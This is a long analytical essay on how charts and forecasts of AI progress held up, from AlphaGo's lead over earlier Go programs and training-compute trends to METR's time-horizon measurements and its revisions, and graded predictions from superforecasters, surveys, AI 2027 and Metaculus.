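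His second objection was about hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. *Hundred and eleventh KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2015) lists Crazy Stone on 18 processor cores and another leading program, DolBaram, on 12. A version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested on 48 processors and one graphics chip was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and the older Zen, and perhaps no stronger than Zen19X. Brundage argued that the chart compared what one or two people could do on a modest machine with what 15 to 20 experts could do on a huge one.

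DeepMind's own ratings weaken the hardware objection, which works well only against the version of AlphaGo with one graphics chip. DeepMind rated that version at 2,181 Elo points, the version with two chips at 2,738, and the version with eight at 2,890. The version that beat Fan Hui had 176 chips and a rating of 3,140, and the largest version had a rating of 3,168. So more than half of the gain between the smallest and largest versions came from the second chip, which any hobbyist could have bought. Crazy Stone and Zen had about 1,900 points on the same scale, roughly 800 below the version with two chips.

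Brundage also made his own forecast before the match with Lee. He plotted AlphaGo's rating against its number of graphics chips, extended the line to allow for the longer thinking time, and estimated a rating of about 3,500, close to Lee's. He gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning, partly because DeepMind seemed confident. AlphaGo won 4–1.

### How far ahead AlphaGo was

Nick Wedd's website computer-go.info lists public games between people and leading Go programs since 1986. Its page *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* explains how he puts the results on one scale. A professional 1 dan counts as an amateur 6⅓ dan, and each further professional rank adds a third of a dan, so a professional 9 dan counts as 9. A handicap of n stones is worth n − ½ ranks. When Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a professional 9 dan, with four stones in March 2012, it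 was therefore playing at about 9 − 3½ = 5.5 dan. In the summer of 2015, Zen won two of three games without a handicap against an amateur 6 dan.

On this scale Fan Hui is 6⅔ dan and Lee is 9. Four reasonable ways of extending the record to March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee, give very different results.

| Starting point | Assumed progress per year | Expected level, March 2016 | AlphaGo's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
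| Zen, March 2012 (5.5 dan) | 1 rank (Grace's long-run rate) | 9.5 dan | half a year behind |
| Zen, summer 2015 (6 dan) | 1 rank | 6.6 dan | 2.4 years |
| Zen, summer 2015 (6 dan) | 0.83 ranks (average since August 2008) | 6.5 dan | 3 years |
| Zen, summer 2015 (6 dan) | 0.15 ranks (average since March 2012) | 6.1 dan | about 20 years |

A lead of ten years or more is right only if the slow progress since 2012 would have continued. Coulom may have assumed something like this. By March 2014 Zen had beaten a player with an estimated rank of 6 dan, a gain of half a rank in two years, and at that pace programs would have needed another 12 years to reach 9 dan. The long-run rate of one rank a year would have given a forecast of March 2017, only a year late. Coulom's forecast was bad, but it was close to what the recent data implied. Anyone using a trend had to decide how much of the past to include,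 and nobody in 2014 could be sure that the slowdown was temporary.

AlphaGo's lead also depends on which match is used. Against Fan Hui in October 2015, the lead was only about half a year at the long-run rate, but the 5–0 win shows only that AlphaGo was at least as strong as Fan, and it may have been much stronger. The lead also depends on which earlier games are counted. In June 2013 Zen, with three handicap stones, beat a player who was 9 dan on another online server, Tygem. By Wedd's rules this win is worth 6.5 dan, almost as much as beating Fan Hui. Wedd acknowledges that rating systems differ considerably and that he treats nearly all of them alike.

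He lists other weaknesses. The programs ran on anything from laptops to supercomputers, and a "leading" program might be a rank or so below the best of its day. People also learn to exploit a program they play often. In 1995 two young players of about 6 dan lost to HandTalk after giving it 13 stones. In 1998 an amateur 5 kyu player who had studied its mistakes beat the commercial version after giving it 17 or 20 stones (the site has both figures). On Wedd's scale these results differ by at least 14 ranks. Monte Carlo programs, whose play is partly random, are harder to exploit in this way.

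Counting processors doesn't settle much either. In August 2008, MoGo used 3,200 processor cores to beat a professional 8 dan with a nine-stone handicap, which works out at 0.2 dan. A month later, Crazy Stone used 8 cores to beat a professional 4 dan with an eight-stone handicap, or −0.2 dan. These are single games, but they suggest that Go programs of that time gained little from a supercomputer. The list of games gives 48 graphics chips for AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui, while the page about the graph gives 176.

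Adding the missing rivals, Zen19X and darkfmcts3, changes the result only a little. If Zen19X was 7 dan in January 2016, then at the long-run rate of improvement it would have been about 7.2 dan in March, which cuts AlphaGo's lead at the Lee match from 2.4 years to 1.8. The 7 dan rating may be too high, because on 23 March, eight days after the match with Lee ended, Zen needed three stones to beat a professional 9 dan, which corresponds to 6.5 dan. darkfmcts3 was weaker than Zen19X, so including it makes no difference.

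These leads are also minimums, because AlphaGo beat Lee easily and faced no stronger opponent in the match. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo ran on a single machine with eight graphics chips, gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones, and still won 77% of the games. That suggests a gap of about four ranks, or four years at the long-run rate. Both kinds of evidence fit a lead of two to four years, which is a real jump but less than ten years. Brundage's own guess was similar, at perhaps a few years.

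Results from after the match could make AlphaGo look even less unusual. Later in 2016 Zen, running on 44 processor cores and four graphics chips, won one of three games without a handicap against Cho Chikun, a professional 9 dan. Cho was 60 and past his best, but on Wedd's scale he counts the same as Lee. A Go chart drawn now using only ordinary computers, as the Swedish chess list does, would show Zen reaching the top within months of AlphaGo. But Zen's programmers could read DeepMind's paper by then, so the chart would leave out AlphaGo's jump while including some of its effects.

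## Charts whose early points were measured or revised later

AlphaGo Zero, the successor to the program that beat Lee, is the highest point on a well-known chart of training compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI system. The chart comes from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, also known as "AI and Compute". The chart covers 15 systems and shows compute doubling every 3.4 months from 2012, a 300,000-fold increase in all.

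OpenAI calculated these training compute values long after most of the systems appeared. AlexNet's developers had reported that training took five to six days on two graphics chips, but not how much compute it used. OpenAI multiplied the chips' speed by the training time, assumed that they ran at 33% of their maximum speed, and got 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a whole day.) Counting the network's operations directly gave 0.0054. OpenAI aimed to be right to within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a 300,000-fold trend. The choice of systems matters more, because OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, and a different list could have given a different slope.

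In 2019 OpenAI added ten older systems to its 2018 compute chart, beginning with the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959. Compute had doubled only about every two years before 2012, so the chart's single straight line became a shallow line that suddenly steepened around 2012.

The older papers often omitted details, and OpenAI tried only to get the order of magnitude right. That is accurate enough to estimate the slope. Compute grew nearly 100-million-fold between 1959 and 2012 at this rate, and a tenfold error at one end would change the doubling time only to about 1.8 or 2.3 years. But ten rough points over 53 years are weak evidence for OpenAI's other conclusion, that "AI winters", when enthusiasm and funding collapsed, had little effect on compute. If compute had stalled for six years, the next system would have used one-eighth of the compute expected from the trend, which is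 within the error.

### Why the doubling time changed

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems and found slower growth since 2010.

| Published | Period covered | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 months |
| 2019 | 1959–2012 | 10 | about 2 years |
| 2022 | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months |
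| 2022 (ordinary systems) | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months |
| 2022 (very large systems) | late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months |

Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, and one of 5.7 months by about 1,500.

OpenAI had not miscalculated. The larger collection has 31 systems from roughly the period of OpenAI's chart, and they give a doubling time of 3.7 months. The systems from December 2017 to early 2022 give 4.5 months. A single line through both periods gives 5.7 months, which is slower growth than in either period alone. This can happen because the line for the later period starts at a level about 20 times lower than where the earlier line ends.

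AlphaGo Zero is a large part of the explanation. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the largest system of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to May 2020. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer to describe two trends. From late 2015, companies with big budgets trained some systems on 10 to 100 times more compute than usual, while ordinary systems continued along their old trend. Separating them turns a jump followed by a stall into two steady lines. The big budgets are a good reason to believe in the split, but the researchers first sorted the systems by intuition and then justified the choice "*post hoc*" with a statistical threshold, and they say they are not confident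 in the distinction. A forecaster in 2016 could not have known which new systems would later count as a separate trend.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* uses a simpler definition of a frontier model: a system counts if it was among the ten largest when it was released. By this definition, compute grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, doubling about every five months. The previous definition gave noticeably slower growth. The new one is better for forecasting because it can be applied without knowing later results. All these revisions still show rapid exponential growth since about 2010, but anyone who relied on the 3.4-month doubling time would have been badly wrong within three years.

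### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon chart depends even more on later measurement, because METR both built and ran the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method.

METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. METR had skilled people attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no usable time.

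Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. It fits a curve to the results, using the formula

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one. If β is only 0.5, the curve is shallower and the 80% horizon drops to under four minutes. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

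Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon h against its release date and fits a straight line by least squares. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Taking the chart back to 2019

METR first published this chart in March 2025, years after the release of the models it plots from 2019 to 2023. METR had at first measured only models from 2023 and 2024, on tasks of at least a minute. The estimated doubling time was about six months using all of these models, but about three months using only those from 2024. METR considered this estimate too unstable to extrapolate, so it wrote 66 very short tasks that much older models could attempt.

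METR's points for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are rough. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR tested the closest substitutes and plotted them at the original release dates. GPT-2 couldn't run in METR's software for longer tasks, so METR assumed it would fail all of them. GPT-2 solved 40% of the short tasks, but some of these were multiple-choice questions that a random guess had a 25% chance of getting right. METR estimated GPT-2's time horizon at two seconds.

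METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the paper's main authors, argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A crude check using only GPT-2 and o3 mostly supports this. The paper gives o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes. A line from GPT-2 to o3 gives a doubling time of 165 days if GPT-2's horizon was half a second and 203 days if it was three seconds. GPT-2 has less influence on the full chart, which has a dozen models.

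The old models were also a modest test of the trend. Without the short tasks, the time horizons of models from 2023 to 2025 doubled every 172 days. Extrapolating back at that rate from the original estimate of 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.8 seconds. The measured value was two and a half times as long, which is a small error for an extrapolation across four years. METR wrote the short tasks before running any models on them, so it couldn't have picked tasks to make GPT-2 fit the trend.

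Adding old points makes a chart look smoother even when no point moves closer to the line. The usual measure of fit, R², is the share of the variation in the points that the line explains. Suppose models are spread evenly along a trend and typically miss it by half a doubling. If the chart covers five doublings, R² is about 0.89. If it covers twelve, R² is 0.98, although the typical miss is the same. METR's two-year chart covered about five doublings, and its six-year chart covered nearly twelve. The longer chart's R² of at least 0.96 is therefore good evidence of a long-run trend, but much weaker evidence that the next model will land close to it.

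### What changed in January and March 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger test. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed 53 and switched to different software for running the models. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most estimates stayed within their old error bars, but some changed a lot.

| Model | Original estimate | January 2026 estimate | Change |
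|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Different METR publications have estimated o3's time horizon at 110, 94 and 121 minutes. There was clear progress between the two versions of GPT-4 on the original tasks, but there is almost none on the new ones.

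Because the old models moved down and the new ones up, the recent trend became steeper. The effect depends on where the line starts.

| Line starts in | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the top row is less reassuring than it looks because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and used their old values in both lines. Those three points are at the early end of the chart, where they have the most influence on a least-squares line. The revision also made the trend slightly less straight.

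The start date matters even more than the change of tasks. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is five doublings above that of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Models would reach it in July 2028 at 196 days per doubling, in September 2027 at 131 days, and in February 2027 at 89 days.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* cites the January figures as confirmation that progress had sped up in 2024, but they confirm this only partly, because most of the tasks were also in the old test. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so have a slightly different trend.

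In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the method had penalized large values of β, which sets the steepness of each curve, and so made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its 50% point lies near the long end of the test, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The mistake therefore raised the horizons of strong models and, by the opposite effect, lowered those of weak ones, which made the trend too steep. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

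This has only a small effect on the doubling time. Two years of growth at 89 days per doubling is about eight doublings, and a 20% cut to the final value removes about a third of a doubling. That would lengthen the doubling time to about 93 days, or slightly more once the older models' horizons go up.

The horizons of the newest models are much less certain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, close to the limit of the test. When METR counted the model as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though this credited the model with more successes. Its few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed the 50% point outwards. Excluding public tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. All these values are within METR's very wide error bars, and most of the reasonable alternatives it tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models.

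METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged test as nearly saturated. The latest change listed on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, dated 8 May 2026, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a chart's newest point is above 16 hours, METR considers that point unreliable.

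### Whether METR picked the neatest chart

The line on the original chart may look straight because of selective publication. Many people have tried to measure AI progress, and those who got messy results may not have published them. The straightest of many measures is poor evidence of a regular trend, for the reasons given earlier in the example with 20 measures. It is also strange that GPT-2, built when AI companies had much less money, falls on the same line as models from a race costing billions of dollars.

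METR's trend held when Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis with different weights for the tasks, with the fastest or slowest human time for each task, with partial credit for incomplete work, and without the hardest group of tasks. They also found exponential progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects, though the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that part of this difference arises because SWE-bench's time estimates are too short for the easiest problems.

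These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting. They don't fully answer the objection, because a measure chosen for its neatness might also pass them. METR also says it used some of the checks to decide on its final method.

The history of the idea is a better defence. In 2023 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed judging AI by the length of the tasks it can do, and others had discussed similar ideas in 2020. METR therefore didn't invent the measure after seeing that it gave a straight line, though it made many smaller choices along the way. Later work by METR also found exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. Horizons for using a computer by sight, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR also mentions a measure that didn't work. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no correlation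 with a model's success, and the author doesn't know why. Models released after March 2025 are a stronger test than any of this, because METR had published the line before it could measure them.

Other critics accept the long trend but distrust its details. *How to game the METR plot* points out that models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The subjects of those tasks are public, so a company could train its models on similar work and raise its score, perhaps without meaning to. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the error bars for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude was obviously more capable.

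METR concedes much of this. In the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors said that METR had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. METR is more confident in the slope than in any single horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's result together. This is a reasonable defence of the trend over six years, but it supports a change of slope less well, because a few unusually easy long tasks would raise the results of only the models strong enough to attempt them.

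*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* raises a related problem about the shape of the curve. Kwa and colleagues had ruled out linear growth and a simple hyperbola, but they accepted that a curve that will later flatten out or accelerate can look just like an exponential so far.

### The Epoch index and the acceleration of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. No single benchmark can compare models over several years, because old models get nearly every question wrong on a hard benchmark and new models get nearly every question right on an easy one. The index links old and new models through benchmarks that each shares with models in between. It estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, much as exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers.

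In a made-up example, an old model scores 50% on an easy test, and a new model scores 50% on a hard test. A third model takes both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. The method converts each score p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, about 2 for 88% and about −2 for 12%. If both tests separate strong models from weak ones equally well, the third model is about 2 units above the old one and about 2 below the new one. The new model is therefore about 4 units above the old one, though they have no test in common.

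If someone later finds mistakes in the easy test and the middle model's score is corrected to 82%, that score converts to about 1.5. The gap between the old and new models then shrinks to 3.5 units, although neither of their own scores has changed. Kwa and colleagues mention this dependence on other models' results as a difference from their own method, which fits each model separately.

Epoch AI can revise an old model's score in a new edition of its index without testing the model again. Adding benchmarks tends to average out the quirks of individual tests, which smooths the chart and improves the measurement. But correcting a benchmark that connects two generations of models can widen or narrow the whole gap between their scores, which changes the chart's slope. Forecasters had no edition to use in the years before Epoch AI created the index.

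The best-known finding from the index is an acceleration in AI progress, which Epoch AI later dated to about April 2024. Yet in November 2024, news reports said progress was slowing down.

METR's original estimates, most of which it published in 2025, also seem to count against those reports. They give a horizon of 8.6 minutes for the GPT-4 of November 2023 and 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, so progress had almost stopped for six months. Then Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18 minutes in June and its updated version reached 29 minutes in October, so by the time of the news reports the best horizon had tripled in five months. OpenAI's o1 reached 39 minutes in December.

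But no reporter could have looked at this chart in November 2024. Even METR, which had found a three-month doubling time using only models from 2024, did not trust the result. The reports may also have meant only that companies were gaining less from making models bigger. Progress could still speed up through other methods, such as the training that taught o1 to reason at length before answering. Someone who now says the acceleration was obvious at the time is relying on data points that researchers measured later and a start date they chose later.

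There is also some doubt about whether the acceleration was real. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker of METR defends extrapolating steady trends and is sceptical of the bend in METR's own chart. He suggests that companies increasingly train models on tasks a computer can mark automatically, which are the kind METR can test, so the measured gains may be real but limited to such tasks. Some of the hardest tasks may favour AI because a model can check its score any number of times. He also thinks the bend could be luck, because the chart has only about 20 effective data points. The bend in Epoch AI's index makes luck less likely, but less so than a separate experiment would, because the two charts share many models.

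The lengths of METR's longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR has human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If it has consistently overestimated them, recent horizons are too long and the acceleration is exaggerated. METR thinks this is likely to some extent, because the largest values in a noisy set are usually too large. Its rough adjustment cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%. However, METR counts only successful human attempts, which could make its task lengths too short, because the people who succeed at a long task may be the fast ones.

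Even the larger cut would not remove the acceleration. Taking 40% off the last value on a two-year line with a doubling time of 89 days raises the doubling time to about 98 days, still half the long-run figure of 196. The acceleration would disappear only if METR found that its horizon estimates for the newest models were several times too high, or that models had improved much less on other kinds of work.

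## What forecasters wrote down before the results

When researchers released the MATH benchmark in January 2021, the best language model solved about 7% of its problems. Accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and the researchers wrote that if that continued, substantial progress would take "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts, made on a platform called Hypermind, of the best scores on MATH and MMLU in June 2022. The forecasters were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. Planned Obsolescence compares their predictions with the results.

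| Test | Score when they forecast | Forecast | Result | Forecast error | Error if they had predicted no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% | +37 points | +43 points |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% | +11 points | +24 points |

The superforecasters' predictions were more accurate than a forecast of no progress, though only slightly so on MATH. They had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, and the actual score was far higher.

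Extrapolating a trend would not have prevented the forecasters' error. MATH was a few months old and had no record of yearly progress, and the only available trend, accuracy against model size, pointed to slow gains. Since there had been no steady progress on MATH, the miss doesn't show that experts ignore steady progress, though people often cite it as proof. It is about as much of a problem for Christiano's view as it is for the forecasters.

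AI researchers did no better than the superforecasters. Steinhardt's published forecast for MATH was lower than theirs, and he thought most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did. One of his doctoral students, Alexander Wei, recalled in July 2025 that he had predicted 30% on MATH by that month and had thought everyone else too optimistic. This is a memory rather than a record, but hindsight bias would normally push a remembered forecast towards the outcome, so he was probably at least that pessimistic. However, he was announcing a success for OpenAI that day, which gave him a reason to exaggerate how wrong he had been.

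Steinhardt's next forecasts were much better. In mid-2022, after seeing one year of rapid progress, he predicted the scores for July 2023 and gave a full probability distribution for each. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, slightly lower than he expected, and the MMLU result was at the 66th, slightly higher.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2016 and again in mid-2022 when machines would reach various milestones. The 2016 answers were reasonably accurate overall, but games and robotics progressed more slowly than the researchers expected and language progressed faster. The 2022 answers were less accurate. The researchers thought machines were years away from writing a high school history essay or answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

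### The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated their predictions. Steinhardt judged that the AI researchers in it forecast MATH and MMLU reasonably well, while the superforecasters were too low again. (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, cited earlier, has experts doing worse than other forecasters in a contest for 2023, so it is unclear who learned more from the first surprise.)

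The tournament's experts and superforecasters both predicted that the most expensive AI training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. According to a reader who looked up the details, the experts had started much higher and lowered their figure after the debate, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Companies seldom publish these costs, so both forecasts are hard to grade. But by the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had revenue of about $30 billion a year, nearly 170 times the tournament's upper figure, so they could easily have afforded to exceed it.

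The median expert on the institute's 2026 panel gave even odds to an eight-hour 80% time horizon by 2030. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but we can compare it with a naive extrapolation. On METR's curve, an 80% horizon of eight hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of 32 hours if β is 1, and of 128 hours if β is 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. At the slow long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, models would reach 32 hours in November 2026 and 128 hours in December 2027. The median expert therefore seems to have expected the trend to slow considerably. Some caution was reasonable because the 12-hour figure is so uncertain, but it would take a large error in that figure to explain a gap of more than two years.

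### Five benchmarks in 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people to forecast the coming year. It got 421 responses, mostly from readers of its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term progress than almost any other group. Epoch AI reviewed their median forecasts for five benchmarks.

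| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast error | Error if they had predicted no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | +0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | +9.2 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | +47 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +48.1 |
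| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +16.7 |

These are good forecasts, and they came from people who expected a great deal of progress. The starting scores for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from o3, which OpenAI had just announced. Some people answered before the survey's organisers had updated their reference figures, so they reasoned from a SWE-bench score of 55% instead of 71.7%. That should have made the SWE-bench forecast too low, but it was still too high.

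Respondents had sensible reasons to expect a high SWE-bench score, since AI companies were working hard to improve it and benchmark scores often rise quickly through the middle of their range. But the median forecast was 88%, and only 87% of the problems had ever been solved by any of the many models Epoch AI had tested. For Cybench, several respondents wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would reveal dangerous hacking abilities. Their mistake was more about what companies would publish than about what AI could do.

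The results also depend on when they were recorded. Epoch AI first put the OSWorld result at 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which attempted only five of the seven tasks. Stronger models might have scored higher, so the forecast, which nearly matched the recorded result, may have been too low.

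Forecasts of AI's wider effects were worse. The median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year.

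Respondents also guessed that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same change for autonomy, and a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons would go from medium to high. All three happened. The average Brier score of these probabilities is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but the contrast with the benchmarks is large.

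### AI 2027 and the misdrawn graph

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might overtake human researchers within about two years. It included numerical predictions so that people could check it, such as that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so the prediction missed by 10.5 points, while a prediction of no change would have missed by 2.5.

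In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and estimated that progress on its quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure is an average across categories of prediction. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Both are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The group chose how to average after it had the results, which would normally be suspicious, but its method gave the lowest of the three figures.

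OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion predicted in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

The project had a mathematical model of how METR's time horizon would grow, and it published a graph meant to illustrate the scenario, but the graph contained an error. Progress in 80% time horizons was running at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path from the model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph.

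Both grades use the same measurements of real AI systems. Ten months after the forecast, a pace of 1.04 would mean, roughly, that AI had reached the horizon the model predicted for 10.4 months, and a pace of 0.66 would mean that it had reached the horizon the graph showed at 6.6 months. Progress looks normal compared with the model but slow compared with the graph, because the graph's curve rose too fast and reached any given horizon in a little under two-thirds of the time the model predicted.

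Anyone who relied on the published graph in 2025 got a forecast that was much too fast, so 0.66 is the right grade for what the project told the public. The model's grade of 1.04 is better evidence of how well the project understood the trend, but it required choices after the fact that grading the graph did not. The model could produce many paths, and the 1.04 comes from a central one among those in which AI became a superhuman programmer in March 2027. It also includes an adjustment for METR's new test of January 2026.

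### Errors that cancelled out on Metaculus

A larger and less enthusiastic set of forecasts gives a different picture. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023, using the site's combined prediction when each question closed.

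The analysis recorded where each result fell in the predicted range. If forecasts are well judged, the results should be spread evenly, with a tenth of them in each tenth of the range. The 69 questions as a whole showed no sign of a bias towards fast or slow progress. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices.

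Such biases can cancel out completely. If every benchmark result fell in the upper half of its range and every other result fell in the lower half, the combined results could split evenly, even though forecasters were wrong in the same direction within each group. Whether forecasters were too cautious about AI therefore depends on what they were forecasting. The direction of the error also varied in the 2025 survey, where the largest underestimate was about money.

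Some of the questions were also poor tests of AI progress. Several questions about computing power concerned a ranking of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics chips. The number of papers that appear in six months depends partly on conference deadlines. Almost all the forecasts came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon afterwards.

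Metaculus forecasts were not very accurate on these questions. Spreading probability evenly over the permitted range would score zero. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, and about 30% of them scored below zero. Accuracy was no worse for distant deadlines than for near ones, and did not improve when more people took part. This suggests that the subject was difficult, or that the forecasters didn't try very hard, despite the prize money.

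### Two forecasts from 2020 that showed their working

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) is unusual because it included the curve as well as the forecast. Finnveden took the results of eight models of different sizes from the GPT-3 paper and sorted the tests into 11 categories. He rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0% and a perfect result as 100%, then plotted them against the models' loss. In most categories, scores rose at similar rates and the trend looked fairly straight.

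He then extended the curves in two ways, as straight lines and as S-curves. A person looking at the data in 2020 could not have told which shape was right, but the choice makes a large difference to the forecast. Suppose the average score is 50% and is rising by 10 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. A straight line reaches 90% after four more tenfold increases. An S-curve with the same slope at 50% needs about 5.5, which means some 30 times as much computing power as the straight line does.

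Finnveden preferred the S-curves as a middle guess, but thought they were more likely to be too low than too high. He expected the straight lines to overestimate scores above 90%. He left three categories, including arithmetic, out of the straight-line fits because their scores had stayed flat and then shot up. He also thought it unlikely that models would master many of the tests within the next hundredfold increase in computing power. A forecast is much more useful when the forecaster also writes down how it will probably fail, because later readers can check the reasoning as well as the number.

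He later updated the graph with larger models, but he also replaced the scaling laws it was based on, so the new version is partly a new forecast. A clean test of the original forecast would plot the new models against the lines he drew in 2020.

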